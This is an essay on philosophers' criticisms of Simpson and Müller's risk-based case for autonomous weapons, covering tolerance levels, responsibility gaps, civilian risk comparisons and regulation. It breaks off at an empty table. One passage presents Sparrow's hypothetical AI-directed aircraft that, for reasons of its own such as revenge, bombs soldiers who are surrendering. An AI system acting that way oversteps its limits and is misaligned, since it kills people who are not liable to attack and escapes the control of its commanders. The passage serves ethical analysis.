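# Critics of Thomas W. Simpson's risk-based case for autonomous weapons

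## How Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A simple example is the Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since the 1970s. It can find and fire on incoming missiles by itself, because no sailor could react fast enough. Weapons that would find and attack tanks or soldiers in the same way are far more controversial, and in 2014 the states party to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing whether to ban them. Most philosophers who had written on the question opposed their use.

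Thomas W. Simpson and Vincent C. Müller defend autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, which appeared online in August 2015 and in print in 2016. They argue that an army may use such weapons if they expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and to as little risk as technology allows. Critics have objected that someone must answer for every wrongful killing, that lower risk does not justify the deaths, that nobody can reliably measure that risk, and that being killed by a machine is a wrong in itself. Some of these critics mention the paper. Others argue against the same conclusion without discussing it, and several wrote before it appeared.

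Simpson and Müller wrote the Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer Robots* (2014), a four-page policy memo for the UN talks. According to the memo, Simpson had served as a Royal Marines officer in Iraq, Afghanistan and Northern Ireland before he taught philosophy and public policy at Oxford, and Müller, then a professor in Thessaloniki, had refused German national service as a conscientious objector.

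### Who has a complaint against being killed

Simpson and Müller work within just war theory, which concerns when a state may go to war and what its soldiers may do during it. A person is liable to attack if they have forfeited the right not to be attacked. By the usual convention, combatants on both sides are liable and non-combatants are not. Simpson and Müller adopt this convention and conclude that combatants have no complaint against being killed. So only non-combatant deaths count against an autonomous weapon in their argument.

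Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this premise is an assumption. "Revisionist" just war theorists such as Jeff McMahan hold that soldiers who fight for a just cause are not liable to attack. Simpson and Müller stay neutral on this and use the conventional view for simplicity, leaving readers to adjust it. A revisionist would have to add the just side's soldiers to the people whose risk matters, which would make the test harder for a weapon to pass.

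Killing a person who is not liable is not always unjust, either. Judith Thomson distinguishes infringing a right, which means overriding it permissibly, from violating it, which means overriding it wrongly. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it kills one. If turning it was permissible, the bystander only infringed that worker's right. The argument needs this distinction because only a violation makes a killing in war unjust, so some civilian deaths can be terrible for the victims without being unjust.

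### Why fewer deaths overall is not the argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already defended autonomous weapons, arguing that fewer people would die if such weapons did the fighting. Simpson and Müller share his conclusion but reject his argument for it. In just war theory, the number of lives saved does not settle what an army may do to a particular person, because a benefit to others is not by itself a reason the victim has to accept. Their main opponent, Robert Sparrow, also works within just war theory. He had argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's wrongful killings, and a defence based only on lives saved would not have answered that objection.

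When writing alone, Müller took an approach similar to Arkin's. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller 2016), he asks whether the weapons would make wars less bad and whether they would make wars more likely. He concludes that they are good news for humanity provided they do not make war substantially more likely. His joint paper with Simpson is meant to stand without that calculation.

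### The tolerance level

Simpson and Müller start from ordinary engineering. Before anyone builds a bridge, someone has to decide what loads, what temperatures and how strong an earthquake it must withstand, and for how many years. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability required of an engineered system its tolerance level. Setting it is partly a moral judgement. It means weighing the cost of construction against the value of the bridge and the harm a collapse would do, and asking who would suffer that harm, because those who bear a risk are not always those who benefit.

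Once the level is fixed, someone is to blame for most collapses. If a driver takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably also the inspector who approved the work. But if the bridge falls after rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a bridge strong enough to withstand that rain would have cost money that could do more good elsewhere.

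Unlike a bridge, a drug cannot be assessed from a single case. If Andy takes Mefloquine, a malaria medicine, and hallucinates, his reaction alone does not show whether the drug is failing. If the standard is that no more than 1 patient in 1,000 should hallucinate, only figures for everyone who took the drug will show whether it meets that standard. This is why public authorities test and license a new drug as a type but inspect each bridge.

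Simpson and Müller also use the drug example to separate responsibility from blame. The drug's maker knowingly sells something that will hurt a few people, so the maker is responsible for those injuries and may owe compensation. But if the drug is worth having and performs as well as morality requires, the maker has done nothing wrong, because no one deserves blame for failing to do what they were not required to do. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap, meaning a harm for which no one is to blame, although someone may be responsible. Sparrow feared a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

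Simpson and Müller have not always kept responsibility and blameworthiness apart. In the chapter he wrote alone, Müller says that in rare cases nobody is responsible, and calls this "the normal gap that we accept in engineering". In a 2024 chapter, *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson says that some person or institution is always responsible, most of all whoever authorises and regulates the weapon, but that perhaps no one is blameworthy. Simpson's position is easier to defend because it leaves the victim's family someone to turn to.

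For autonomous weapons, the tolerance level would specify how reliably they must attack combatants only. The duties then divide much as they do for bridges and drugs:

- Public authorities must set the level, test each type of weapon and license it. Civilians never consented to the risk, so this is a duty, and officials who neglect it are to blame for deaths that proper regulation would have prevented.
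- Engineers must design and build the weapon to the required level, and are to blame for wrongful deaths from malfunctions if they fall short of it.
- Commanders must use it only in the conditions for which it has a licence. Soldiers who send it outside those conditions are to blame for what follows.

The Blavatnik School of Government memo explains why states might not regulate themselves. A government at war gains when it moves danger from its own soldiers to foreign civilians, and a weapon that shoots too freely still hits its military targets. The memo therefore proposes international technical standards and would extend the law of war crimes to anyone, including manufacturers, who distributes or uses a weapon that doesn't meet them.

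If the tolerance level is less than perfect, the weapon will sometimes kill a civilian even though everyone has done their duty. Simpson and Müller illustrate such a level with the figure of one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants, but they do not propose it as a standard. If morality did permit that level, such a death would infringe the victim's right, but no one would be to blame.

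### Whether any failure is acceptable

A strict tolerance level permits no failures, so someone is to blame for each one unless there is an excuse. Simpson and Müller set out a good case for demanding this level for autonomous weapons before they answer it. When country B sends machines to fight in country A, A's civilians face a new risk of death. They did not agree to it, nothing can compensate them for their deaths, and they seem to get nothing in return. B's soldiers are safe because B has moved the danger onto people who were never liable to attack. People who cross a bridge, by contrast, choose to cross and want to get to the other side. A closer comparison is the world of *The Wind in the Willows* in the early days of motoring, where the Toads have cars and the Rats, Badgers and Moles go on foot. In that world someone, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian.

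Simpson and Müller make the objection precise with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 of them can be expected to die. Lenman compares two ways of reducing the risk, policies E and F. Simpson and Müller add policies G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
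| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Anyone who only counts deaths will prefer F to E. Of the 11 deaths under F, one is among the 19 million and ten are among the remaining million, who could have expected only two deaths if nobody had acted. F raises their risk of death fivefold to protect everyone else. Lenman's Precaution Thesis rules this out, because it requires those who impose risk to take reasonable precautions for each person affected, and those precautions must be justifiable by that person's own reasons. No one in the million has a reason of their own to accept F.

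According to the objection, autonomous weapons have the structure of F, with A's civilians as the unlucky million. Simpson and Müller answer that the objection wrongly takes peace as the baseline. A's civilians are already at risk from B's human soldiers, who also kill civilians unjustly. Let r1 be a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and r2 the risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. If r2 is lower than r1, the civilians are safer than they would have been, so they do get something in return.

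Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a dam that a council builds above a valley where floods sometimes drown villagers. The villagers now face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they are better off as long as this is less likely to drown them than the old floods were. The analogy answers the objection that the risk is new. It is less apt in another respect, because a dam does not affect whether floods come, while a government with safer ways of fighting might start a war it would otherwise have avoided. Simpson and Müller concede that possibility at the end of the paper.

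If r2 is lower than r1, the right comparison is with policy G. B's soldiers correspond to the ten million people whose risk disappears, and A's civilians to the ten million whose risk falls without disappearing. Nobody is worse off than before or than under E, because half the population has the same 1 in 1 million risk under both policies and the other half has none under G. Someone could still complain that G is unequal, since H would produce the same ten deaths and share the risk evenly. Simpson and Müller agree that the Precaution Thesis requires H where it is available, but they hold that it is not available in war. The technology can take B's soldiers off the battlefield but not A's civilians, so the civilians face either r1 or the lower r2.

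Anyone who refuses G when H is impossible must think that equality of risk matters more than how much risk anyone faces. On that view, it would be wrong to rescue some people when one could not rescue all, and Oskar Schindler should have saved no one. This argument seems right, but Simpson and Müller only briefly support the claim that H is unavailable, and that claim depends on which options a state has. A state could keep some of its soldiers in harm's way if that made civilians safer still, which would move the outcome partway from G to H.

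### The two conditions

The tolerance level for autonomous weapons therefore has to meet two conditions, and the more demanding of them sets the level:

1. r2 must be lower than r1. If the weapons put civilians at greater risk than human soldiers do, no one may use them.
2. r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible. If engineers can build a weapon that never attacks the wrong person, they must. If they cannot, "the best we can do is good enough".

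The requirement that r2 be lower than r1 is stricter than the one some military ethicists would set. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin have proposed that soldiers may protect themselves with tactics that increase the danger to civilians on the other side. If they were right, an army could sometimes use autonomous weapons even where r2 was higher than r1. Simpson and Müller reject the proposal, though they know this makes their own case harder to prove. The law might also justifiably be stricter than morality, because holding someone legally liable for every failure could give states and manufacturers a strong incentive to prevent deaths.

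The Blavatnik School of Government memo adds a restriction that is not in the paper. Remotely piloted weapons already keep soldiers out of danger while a human still decides when to fire, so the memo would allow autonomous killing only for a compelling military reason. It lists three such reasons: the fight moves too fast for a human, there are too many machines for people to control, or the link between operator and weapon may fail.

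Simpson and Müller think some real weapons will pass this test, though they call it "a deep and difficult question" whether r2 is likely to be lower than r1, and note that technologists disagree about it. They think the most obvious cases are in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. They also give examples from two wars that were under way when they wrote. In Eastern Ukraine, a weapon patrolling the border could identify Russian armoured vehicles and artillery by their heat and shape. In Syria, Islamic State fighters favoured pick-up trucks with a heavy machine gun or anti-aircraft gun mounted on the back, and a weapon could patrol areas where the group was known to operate and attack only trucks of this kind. Simpson and Müller expected software good enough for this within a decade, and acknowledged that enemies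 would learn to use camouflage or hide behind human shields.

All of these weapons recognise machines. Telling a fighter from a farmer is harder, and Müller concedes in the companion chapter that it "is likely to be very difficult for some time". A decade later, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an entry that Müller rewrote in 2026, describes autonomous weapons as a reality at least for easily identifiable targets such as missiles, vehicles, ships and buildings. This confirms the technical forecast but does not establish that r2 is lower than r1, which depends on how many civilians die as well as on whether the weapon can find a tank.

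Simpson and Müller describe the two conditions only as necessary for just use, so a weapon that met both might still be wrong to use. Autonomous weapons might make governments too ready to go to war, or let them fight without the consent of their people. An army of machines has no soldiers who could refuse to fight in an unjust war. The weapons might also cause widespread psychological damage to the people living beneath them. Simpson and Müller leave these worries open, though they reply more fully to the objections that being killed by a robot is horrifying and that it is disrespectful. Their practical conclusion is the slogan "Regulate; don't ban", which they had already used as the subtitle of their 2014 memo.

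### What the authors have written since

Neither author appears to have published a reply to critics of the paper. After a group of AI experts called for a ban in an open letter, Simpson argued for regulation and arms control instead in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, but he was answering the campaign for a ban rather than critics of the paper. The publications listed on the Blavatnik School of Government's *Tom Simpson* page include exchanges with critics on freedom and trust, but none on autonomous weapons.

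Müller restated the central idea in one sentence of the survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), writing that we do not assume that someone is responsible for every event and that "the real issue may well be the distribution of risk". The survey was posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, but its text is dated April 2020. The rewritten Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is newer. Its section on weapons does not return to the distribution of risk, though it does say that a total ban "now seems off the cards".

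Simpson restates the argument most fully in a 2024 chapter, which is mainly about software that advises commanders. The chapter repeats both conditions and adds what McMahan calls wide proportionality, the requirement that the harm an act does to innocent people be weighed against the good it can be expected to do. It cites Sparrow's original 2007 article but none of the criticism of the 2016 paper.

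## Whether someone must answer for every wrongful killing

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) contains the objection that Simpson and Müller set out to answer. Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft does this knowingly and for reasons of its own, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps to avenge other machines lost in battle. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it in this case.

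Robert Sparrow thinks a just war requires some person to take responsibility for the decision to kill. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least this much, and that without it "we treat our enemy like vermin". In his view, the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. The rules of war also depend on there being such a person, because they are instructions to people, and nobody can prosecute a crime that has no culprit.

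Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that it would sometimes be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a death. But he rules out any weapon that typically causes deaths for which no one can justly be held responsible. He objects to anti-personnel mines partly on this ground, because they kill without anyone deciding who dies.

The aircraft's designers could be responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepts that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

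The commander who sent the aircraft is the more obvious person to hold responsible. Sparrow agrees that the commander would be responsible if autonomy meant only unpredictability. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells may go astray, and is responsible if they do. But an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, and the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it. Sparrow argues that the more the machine controls the choice, the less fair it is to punish the commander.

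Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing.

Sparrow's conclusion applies only to machines that are too independent to be tools but are not moral persons. He says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. He does not think human approval of each attack would solve the problem for long, because battles will become too fast for it. Even a human who makes the final decision may be relying on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

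### The reply from child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who sent the child do not control what happens, but the child understands too little to be responsible. Sparrow thinks this is part of what is wrong with using children in war.

Simpson and Müller accept that such responsibility gaps exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed James Bulger, a British toddler. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. But Simpson and Müller deny that killings by child soldiers leave such a gap. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out.

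Kony wanted unjust killings, so his case might seem too easy. Simpson and Müller therefore add a case in which the task itself is innocent. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out unsupervised is negligent and is responsible for any crash that results, even if the learner is nearly competent. Likewise, officers and politicians who send out a machine that is not fit to decide whom to kill are responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

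This is a good answer to the comparison with children. Sparrow infers from the adults' lack of control that they are not responsible, but giving up control can itself be the wrong that makes them responsible.

### When the weapon is competent but unpredictable

The reply works because the child and the learner are incompetent. Sparrow had already said that unreliability is not the main problem with child soldiers, since a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. A weapon might pass every test and attack the wrong people less often than trained soldiers do, yet one day bomb surrendering men for reasons nobody foresaw. Whoever deployed it would not have been negligent in the way that someone who arms a child is.

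The driving example counts against Simpson and Müller. A learner who passes the driving test takes over responsibility from the instructor, but a weapon cannot be responsible, so if passing its test relieves the humans of responsibility, nobody has it. The child-soldier reply does not cover this case.

Johannes Himmelreich has a better argument for holding the commander responsible. As Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon (2025) describe it in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, a commander who cannot control a particular harm can still control the risk of it. This is also why an officer is responsible for stray shells. Sparrow would answer that shells do not choose their targets. But when a competent adult's crime relieves their employer of responsibility, it does so because the adult is responsible instead. It is hard to see why a weapon's choice should have the same effect, since the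 weapon cannot be responsible.

Even so, a commander who used the weapon only as licensed, and took only a morally permissible risk, would be responsible but not blameworthy, so the blameworthiness gap remains. For competent weapons, Simpson and Müller therefore have to rely on the tolerance level, and the comparison with child soldiers gives their argument little support.

Simpson and Müller apply the tolerance level only to machines with limited autonomy, such as automated elevators. They conjecture that a machine exceeds this limit if it can decide on its own ends. A weapon built to destroy tanks can't do that, however cleverly it finds them, but Sparrow's aircraft apparently can if it bombs people for revenge. The hard case is a machine that can change its ends but has behaved perfectly in every test. Simpson and Müller could say that such a machine is not really competent, because the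 tests measured how it behaved with ends that it may later abandon. Deploying it would then be negligent, and the child-soldier reply would apply again.

### Whether a bridge is a good model for a learning machine

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make the most direct published criticism of the tolerance level. They argue that people who worry about "the" responsibility gap are running together four problems:

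- **Culpability:** nobody is to blame for a harm, because nobody could have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain to one another what they did and why, as when a doctor cannot give the reasons for a computer's diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain their decisions to the public.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it.

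Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Simpson and Müller's view a sophisticated form of "deflationism", the position that the culpability gap is neither new nor a real problem. A cruder deflationist would say that gaps do not matter if fewer people die, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognise that Simpson and Müller also try to respect individual rights and distribute risk fairly. The two critics agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but object that the tolerance level does not provide a fair way to decide which ones.

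One reason is that it assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what a careful bridge-builder does, so they can tell when one has been careless, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can set such standards for systems that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that the law's usual assumptions about what a defendant could foresee may not fit machines whose behaviour is emergent. The assumption that one person has exclusive control is also doubtful when manufacturers, programmers and users all shape what the machine does.

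Simpson and Müller's text supports this criticism, since they write that they "have presumed" that responsibility for engineered systems works the same way in war as in civilian life. Their drug example does help them, because it shows that regulators can set an acceptable rate of harm without being able to predict individual cases. But unlike a drug, a weapon that keeps learning may change after its trials.

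Simpson and Müller can also fall back on their requirement that weapons be thoroughly tested and licensed before use. Under that requirement, if nobody can say what reasonable care is for some weapon, no one may deploy it. Their principle would then survive the criticism, but fewer weapons would satisfy it, perhaps only those that recognise tanks and ships and do not learn in the field.

### Who decides what is good enough

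Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to the phrase "as low as technologically feasible". They fear that it turns a moral question into a technical one and leaves the answer to engineers, who may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect. There is a precedent in medical negligence cases, where courts have moved away from relying only on the opinion of other doctors because a profession's view of good practice can be biased or too conservative.

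This reading of the paper is mostly unfair. Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level "a normative concept" and say that setting it involves moral as well as practical considerations. They also leave regulation to public authorities, not engineers. The phrase about feasibility comes from only one of their two conditions. The other requires that civilians be safer than they would be with human soldiers, and no engineer can waive it by saying that the weapon is the best available.

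The worry is more convincing as a prediction about how regulation would work. Almost any weapon could be made a little safer with more money or another year of development, so someone must decide when to stop. Simpson and Müller say that a bridge's cost may be weighed against its safety, but they do not say how much weight a state may give to cost when the people at risk are foreign civilians. Officials would also depend on the weapon's makers to tell them how much safer it could be made.

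An international standard would leave less of this to the state that wants the weapon, but the UN talks have been slow to produce one. Oimann's survey *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), published in 2023, notes that the talks had not even agreed on a definition, and that the United States, Russia and Israel considered existing law sufficient while other parties wanted a complete ban. In 2023 the states in the talks gave an expert group until their 2026 review conference to formulate elements of a possible agreement, binding or not. The group works by consensus, so a state that sees no need for new rules can block them.

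### Duties before and after a death

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that the tolerance level deals with blame but neglects the other gaps. They say it gives engineers no reason to improve on the state of the art, for example by looking for safer and more predictable designs. They add that it doesn't encourage engineers and the public to discuss what level of safety would be reasonable.

The duties that Simpson and Müller give engineers, commanders and officials apply before anyone dies. The demand that the risk to civilians be as low as feasible also gives engineers a target, though a less demanding one if "feasible" means feasible with today's technology. But the paper does not explain how people come to fulfil these duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the law but use a new weapon illegally, because they had too little training or could not resist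 pressure from their superiors. Simpson and Müller can say that those soldiers are to blame, but blaming them does not prepare the next soldiers any better.

The criticism is stronger on public accountability, which requires a forum that can question officials and pass judgement on them. In Simpson and Müller's example, country B's officials license the weapons and answer to B's parliament and voters, while the people who may die live in country A. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but they do not say how A's civilians could question a well-governed state.

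A Utrecht University student thesis, *Robots, Bridges, and Responsibiliy*, defends Simpson and Müller and concludes that the additional gaps do not show that their theory is false. That seems right, since a theory of when a killing is blameworthy can be true without being a theory of public accountability. But the paper ends by recommending regulation, which needs both kinds of theory.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which requires the weapon, together with the people and organisation around it, to respond to the relevant human reasons. At least one person involved must also understand what the system can and cannot do, and accept that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that autonomous systems can meet these conditions on present-day battlefields, where what matters morally is too hard for a machine to interpret,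 but they think that some could in simpler surroundings. Simpson and Müller likewise find their clearest cases underwater, in space and in the air, so the two sides may disagree about fewer weapons than one would expect from their theories.

### Whether these deaths are accidents

Oimann places Simpson and Müller among those who deny that responsibility gaps are a new moral problem. Some writers in this group, such as Patrick Taylor Smith, argue that human soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody answers. Others, such as Sebastian Köhler, treat the gaps as accidents. Köhler compares intelligent machines to police dogs and racehorses. Handlers are often responsible for the harm these animals do, but if everyone took proper care, a bite or a fall may be an accident. Oimann reads Simpson and Müller as also treating the gaps as accidents, and concludes that they explain the gap away.

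This fits the example of the bridge that collapses in exceptional rain, but not the drug example. There, Simpson and Müller argue that the maker is not to blame for the side effects but remains responsible for them.

"Accident" is also a misleading word for some of these deaths. A government that licensed a weapon expected to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants would know that civilians were going to die and roughly how many, though not which ones. If the licence was justified, the government may not deserve blame, but it could hardly deny to the families that its decision contributed to the deaths.

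### Too few responsible people, or too many

More recently, Oimann and Tollon have argued that the debate has stalled because its participants disagree, usually without saying so, about which is more basic, being responsible or holding someone responsible. On one view, facts about a person's knowledge and control settle whether they are responsible, and other people's reactions are at best evidence of it. On the other, which comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", responsibility depends on our practices of blame and resentment. Sparrow holds the first view, and Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held the second and believed in responsibility gaps.

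They cite Simpson and Müller only in a note, as an example of treating gaps as accidents, and do not discuss the tolerance level. But Simpson and Müller appear to be on Sparrow's side of this division. They hold that a person who did everything morality required is not to blame, however much the victim's family resents it. If so, their dispute with Sparrow is about what morality requires and who controls what, and the two sides could settle it without first deciding whether Strawson was right.

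*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two, with one concept for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and another for cases where control is misaligned. Simpson and Müller's blameworthiness gap is not a case of the first kind, because an investigator who knew every fact would still find nobody to blame.

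Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm caused by AI involves too many responsible people, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an explanation, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. Kiener generalises that a person must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

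With AI, many people meet this condition. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Dan's part does not excuse Carol, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them. In a real case there would also be testers, regulators and safety consultants. The difficulty is then practical, because nobody can question them all and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few.

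Kiener does not cite Simpson and Müller, but he adds something their paper needs. They say that a responsible but blameless person may owe compensation. Kiener says that such a person may also owe an explanation, which Sparrow too thinks the relatives of the dead should have. An explanation would not give Sparrow someone to try for war crimes. Kiener responds that blame may still follow if the answers reveal fault, and that anyone who wants more must show why blame is needed where nobody was at fault.

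That is a fair challenge, but Kiener's standard is hard to meet in war. A lorry driver can visit the child's parents, but the family of a civilian killed by an autonomous weapon would have to put their questions to the officials, engineers and officers of an enemy state. The family could not identify most of these people, and many of them would be forbidden to reply.

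## Whether a lower risk to civilians is enough, and whether it can be measured

Simpson and Müller justify autonomous weapons by comparing them with human soldiers. Sparrow criticised comparisons of this kind in *Robots and Respect* (2016). His main target was Arkin, and he does not cite Simpson and Müller's paper. But his objections matter for their version too, because they concern the comparison itself.

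### Killing two civilians where others kill three

Arkin argues that soldiers often behave badly in war, so a machine could improve on them without being perfect. Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers typically kill three. Soldiers are able and free to avoid such killings entirely, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from them, even though they seldom achieve it. Sparrow, who credits much of this argument to Daniel Brunstetter and George Lucas, concludes that using a machine likely to break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

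Simpson and Müller can reply that his example is about deliberate or negligent killing, whereas the deaths they would permit come from malfunctions that happen despite due precautions. Nobody expects soldiers to avoid every such mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes one from August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos took responsibility at once, but his mistake was not a crime.

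This reply answers only part of Sparrow's objection. A civilian's risk from human soldiers, r1, includes murder and reckless shooting as well as honest mistakes, and an army has a duty to prevent those crimes whether or not it buys machines. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians, four of them through crimes that better discipline would prevent. A weapon that wrongly killed seven would be safer than those soldiers, but less safe than disciplined soldiers, who would wrongly kill six. It would still be wrong to leave civilians at the greater risk while the army reforms, but the army could not treat its own indiscipline as a permanent reason to use the weapon. Simpson and Müller's second condition doesn't require the army to reform, because it concerns only what technology can achieve.

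### Choosing under a threat

Some defenders of remote warfare appeal to what civilians want. Brian Williams, who wrote a book on the CIA's drone campaign, argues that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the attacker is in effect telling civilians to accept the machines or face its soldiers. Choosing the machines may be rational, but that choice does not justify the attack.

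This objection is weaker against Williams's example than against Simpson and Müller's. In Pakistan, the drones and the soldiers people feared belonged to different states, so the Americans were not the source of the worse alternative. In Simpson and Müller's example, country B controls both the autonomous weapons and the alternative to them. Simpson and Müller do not claim that A's civilians have consented, but they ask why those civilians would not reasonably agree to r2, their risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons, when the alternative is the higher r1. The civilians could answer that B should not be putting them at risk at all.

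The dam analogy leaves out this possibility because the council did not cause the floods. Suppose instead that the council drowns some villagers every spring by opening a sluice, and now offers a dam that would drown fewer. If it has no good reason to open the sluice, the villagers can tell it to stop. If opening the sluice is the only way to save a city from a much worse flood, the villagers may have to bear some risk, but the council owes them at least the safer dam.

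So the analogy works much better if B is fighting a just war. Even then, the civilians have not consented. In a longer manuscript version of *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that some of them may have voted and demonstrated against the government that gave B its just cause. If anything justifies the risk to them, it is the importance of B's cause and the lack of a safer way to pursue it.

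If B is the aggressor, a lower r2 still gives it a reason to use the machines, much as a kidnapper has a reason to feed his captive, but it does not give A's civilians a benefit that justifies the danger. Simpson and Müller could answer that the conventional rules on conduct in war apply to both sides whatever their cause, and that they are only asking which weapons an army may use once it is fighting. That position is consistent but narrower than the dam example suggests, because the villagers are better off than if the council had not acted, while A's civilians would be better off if B did not attack at all.

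### Safer than which alternative

An army that wants to protect its soldiers can also use remotely piloted weapons. Simpson and Müller note that drones redistribute risk as autonomous weapons do, and that defenders of drones think they already endanger civilians less than the alternatives do, though others dispute this. If a drone with a human operator is safer for civilians than an autonomous weapon, B cannot justify the autonomous weapon by pointing out that its infantry would endanger civilians more.

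Read literally, the second condition might permit full autonomy even where human control is feasible and safer, because it requires only that r2 be as low as technology allows. But Simpson and Müller justify the condition on the grounds that anything less would be a failure to take reasonable precautions, and choosing the more dangerous of two available weapons is such a failure. If the condition is read in light of that reason, it rules out full autonomy in these cases.

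In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Erich Riesen asks that autonomous weapons follow the laws of war at least as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a drone. Riesen, who uses Simpson and Müller's idea of a tolerance level, thinks matching that average is enough because the weapons would also spare soldiers and drone pilots guilt and psychological harm. Simpson and Müller could accept that as a reason to choose between two equally safe weapons, but not as a reason to choose a slightly more dangerous one, because they deny that an army may raise the risk to civilians to protect its own people.

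Human control is not always available, as Simpson and Müller recognised in their 2014 memo. Sparrow gives the example of submarines, which must stay out of radio contact to avoid detection. A weapon could refer only uncertain cases to a human, but Sparrow argues that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to recognise the hard ones. Where nobody can supervise the weapon, the alternatives to using it are to send soldiers or not to attack.

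The possibility of not attacking raises a further problem, because r1 and r2 are both risks given that there is a war. If autonomous weapons halve the danger to civilians in a war but make war three times as likely, civilians face one and a half times as much danger overall. Simpson and Müller call this kind of objection "serious". Riesen replies that the objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer for soldiers, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons would be worse than earlier ones. Sparrow agrees that the worry is not specific to autonomous weapons. But a danger common to many weapons can still be large. If those who impose a risk must take precautions against it, as the Precaution Thesis requires, it seems wrong to leave the whole burden of proof with the critics.

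### How an average can hide a sacrifice

Even when the weapon is compared with the right alternative, a lower average risk may not be enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that hunts pick-up trucks with guns mounted on the back. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100,000 civilians live in the area and 4,000 of them drive pick-ups. Human soldiers would put every civilian at the same risk. The weapon would put most civilians at lower risk than the soldiers would, but it sometimes mistakes a load of pipes for a gun.

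| Group | People | Risk from human soldiers | Expected deaths | Risk with autonomous weapons | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
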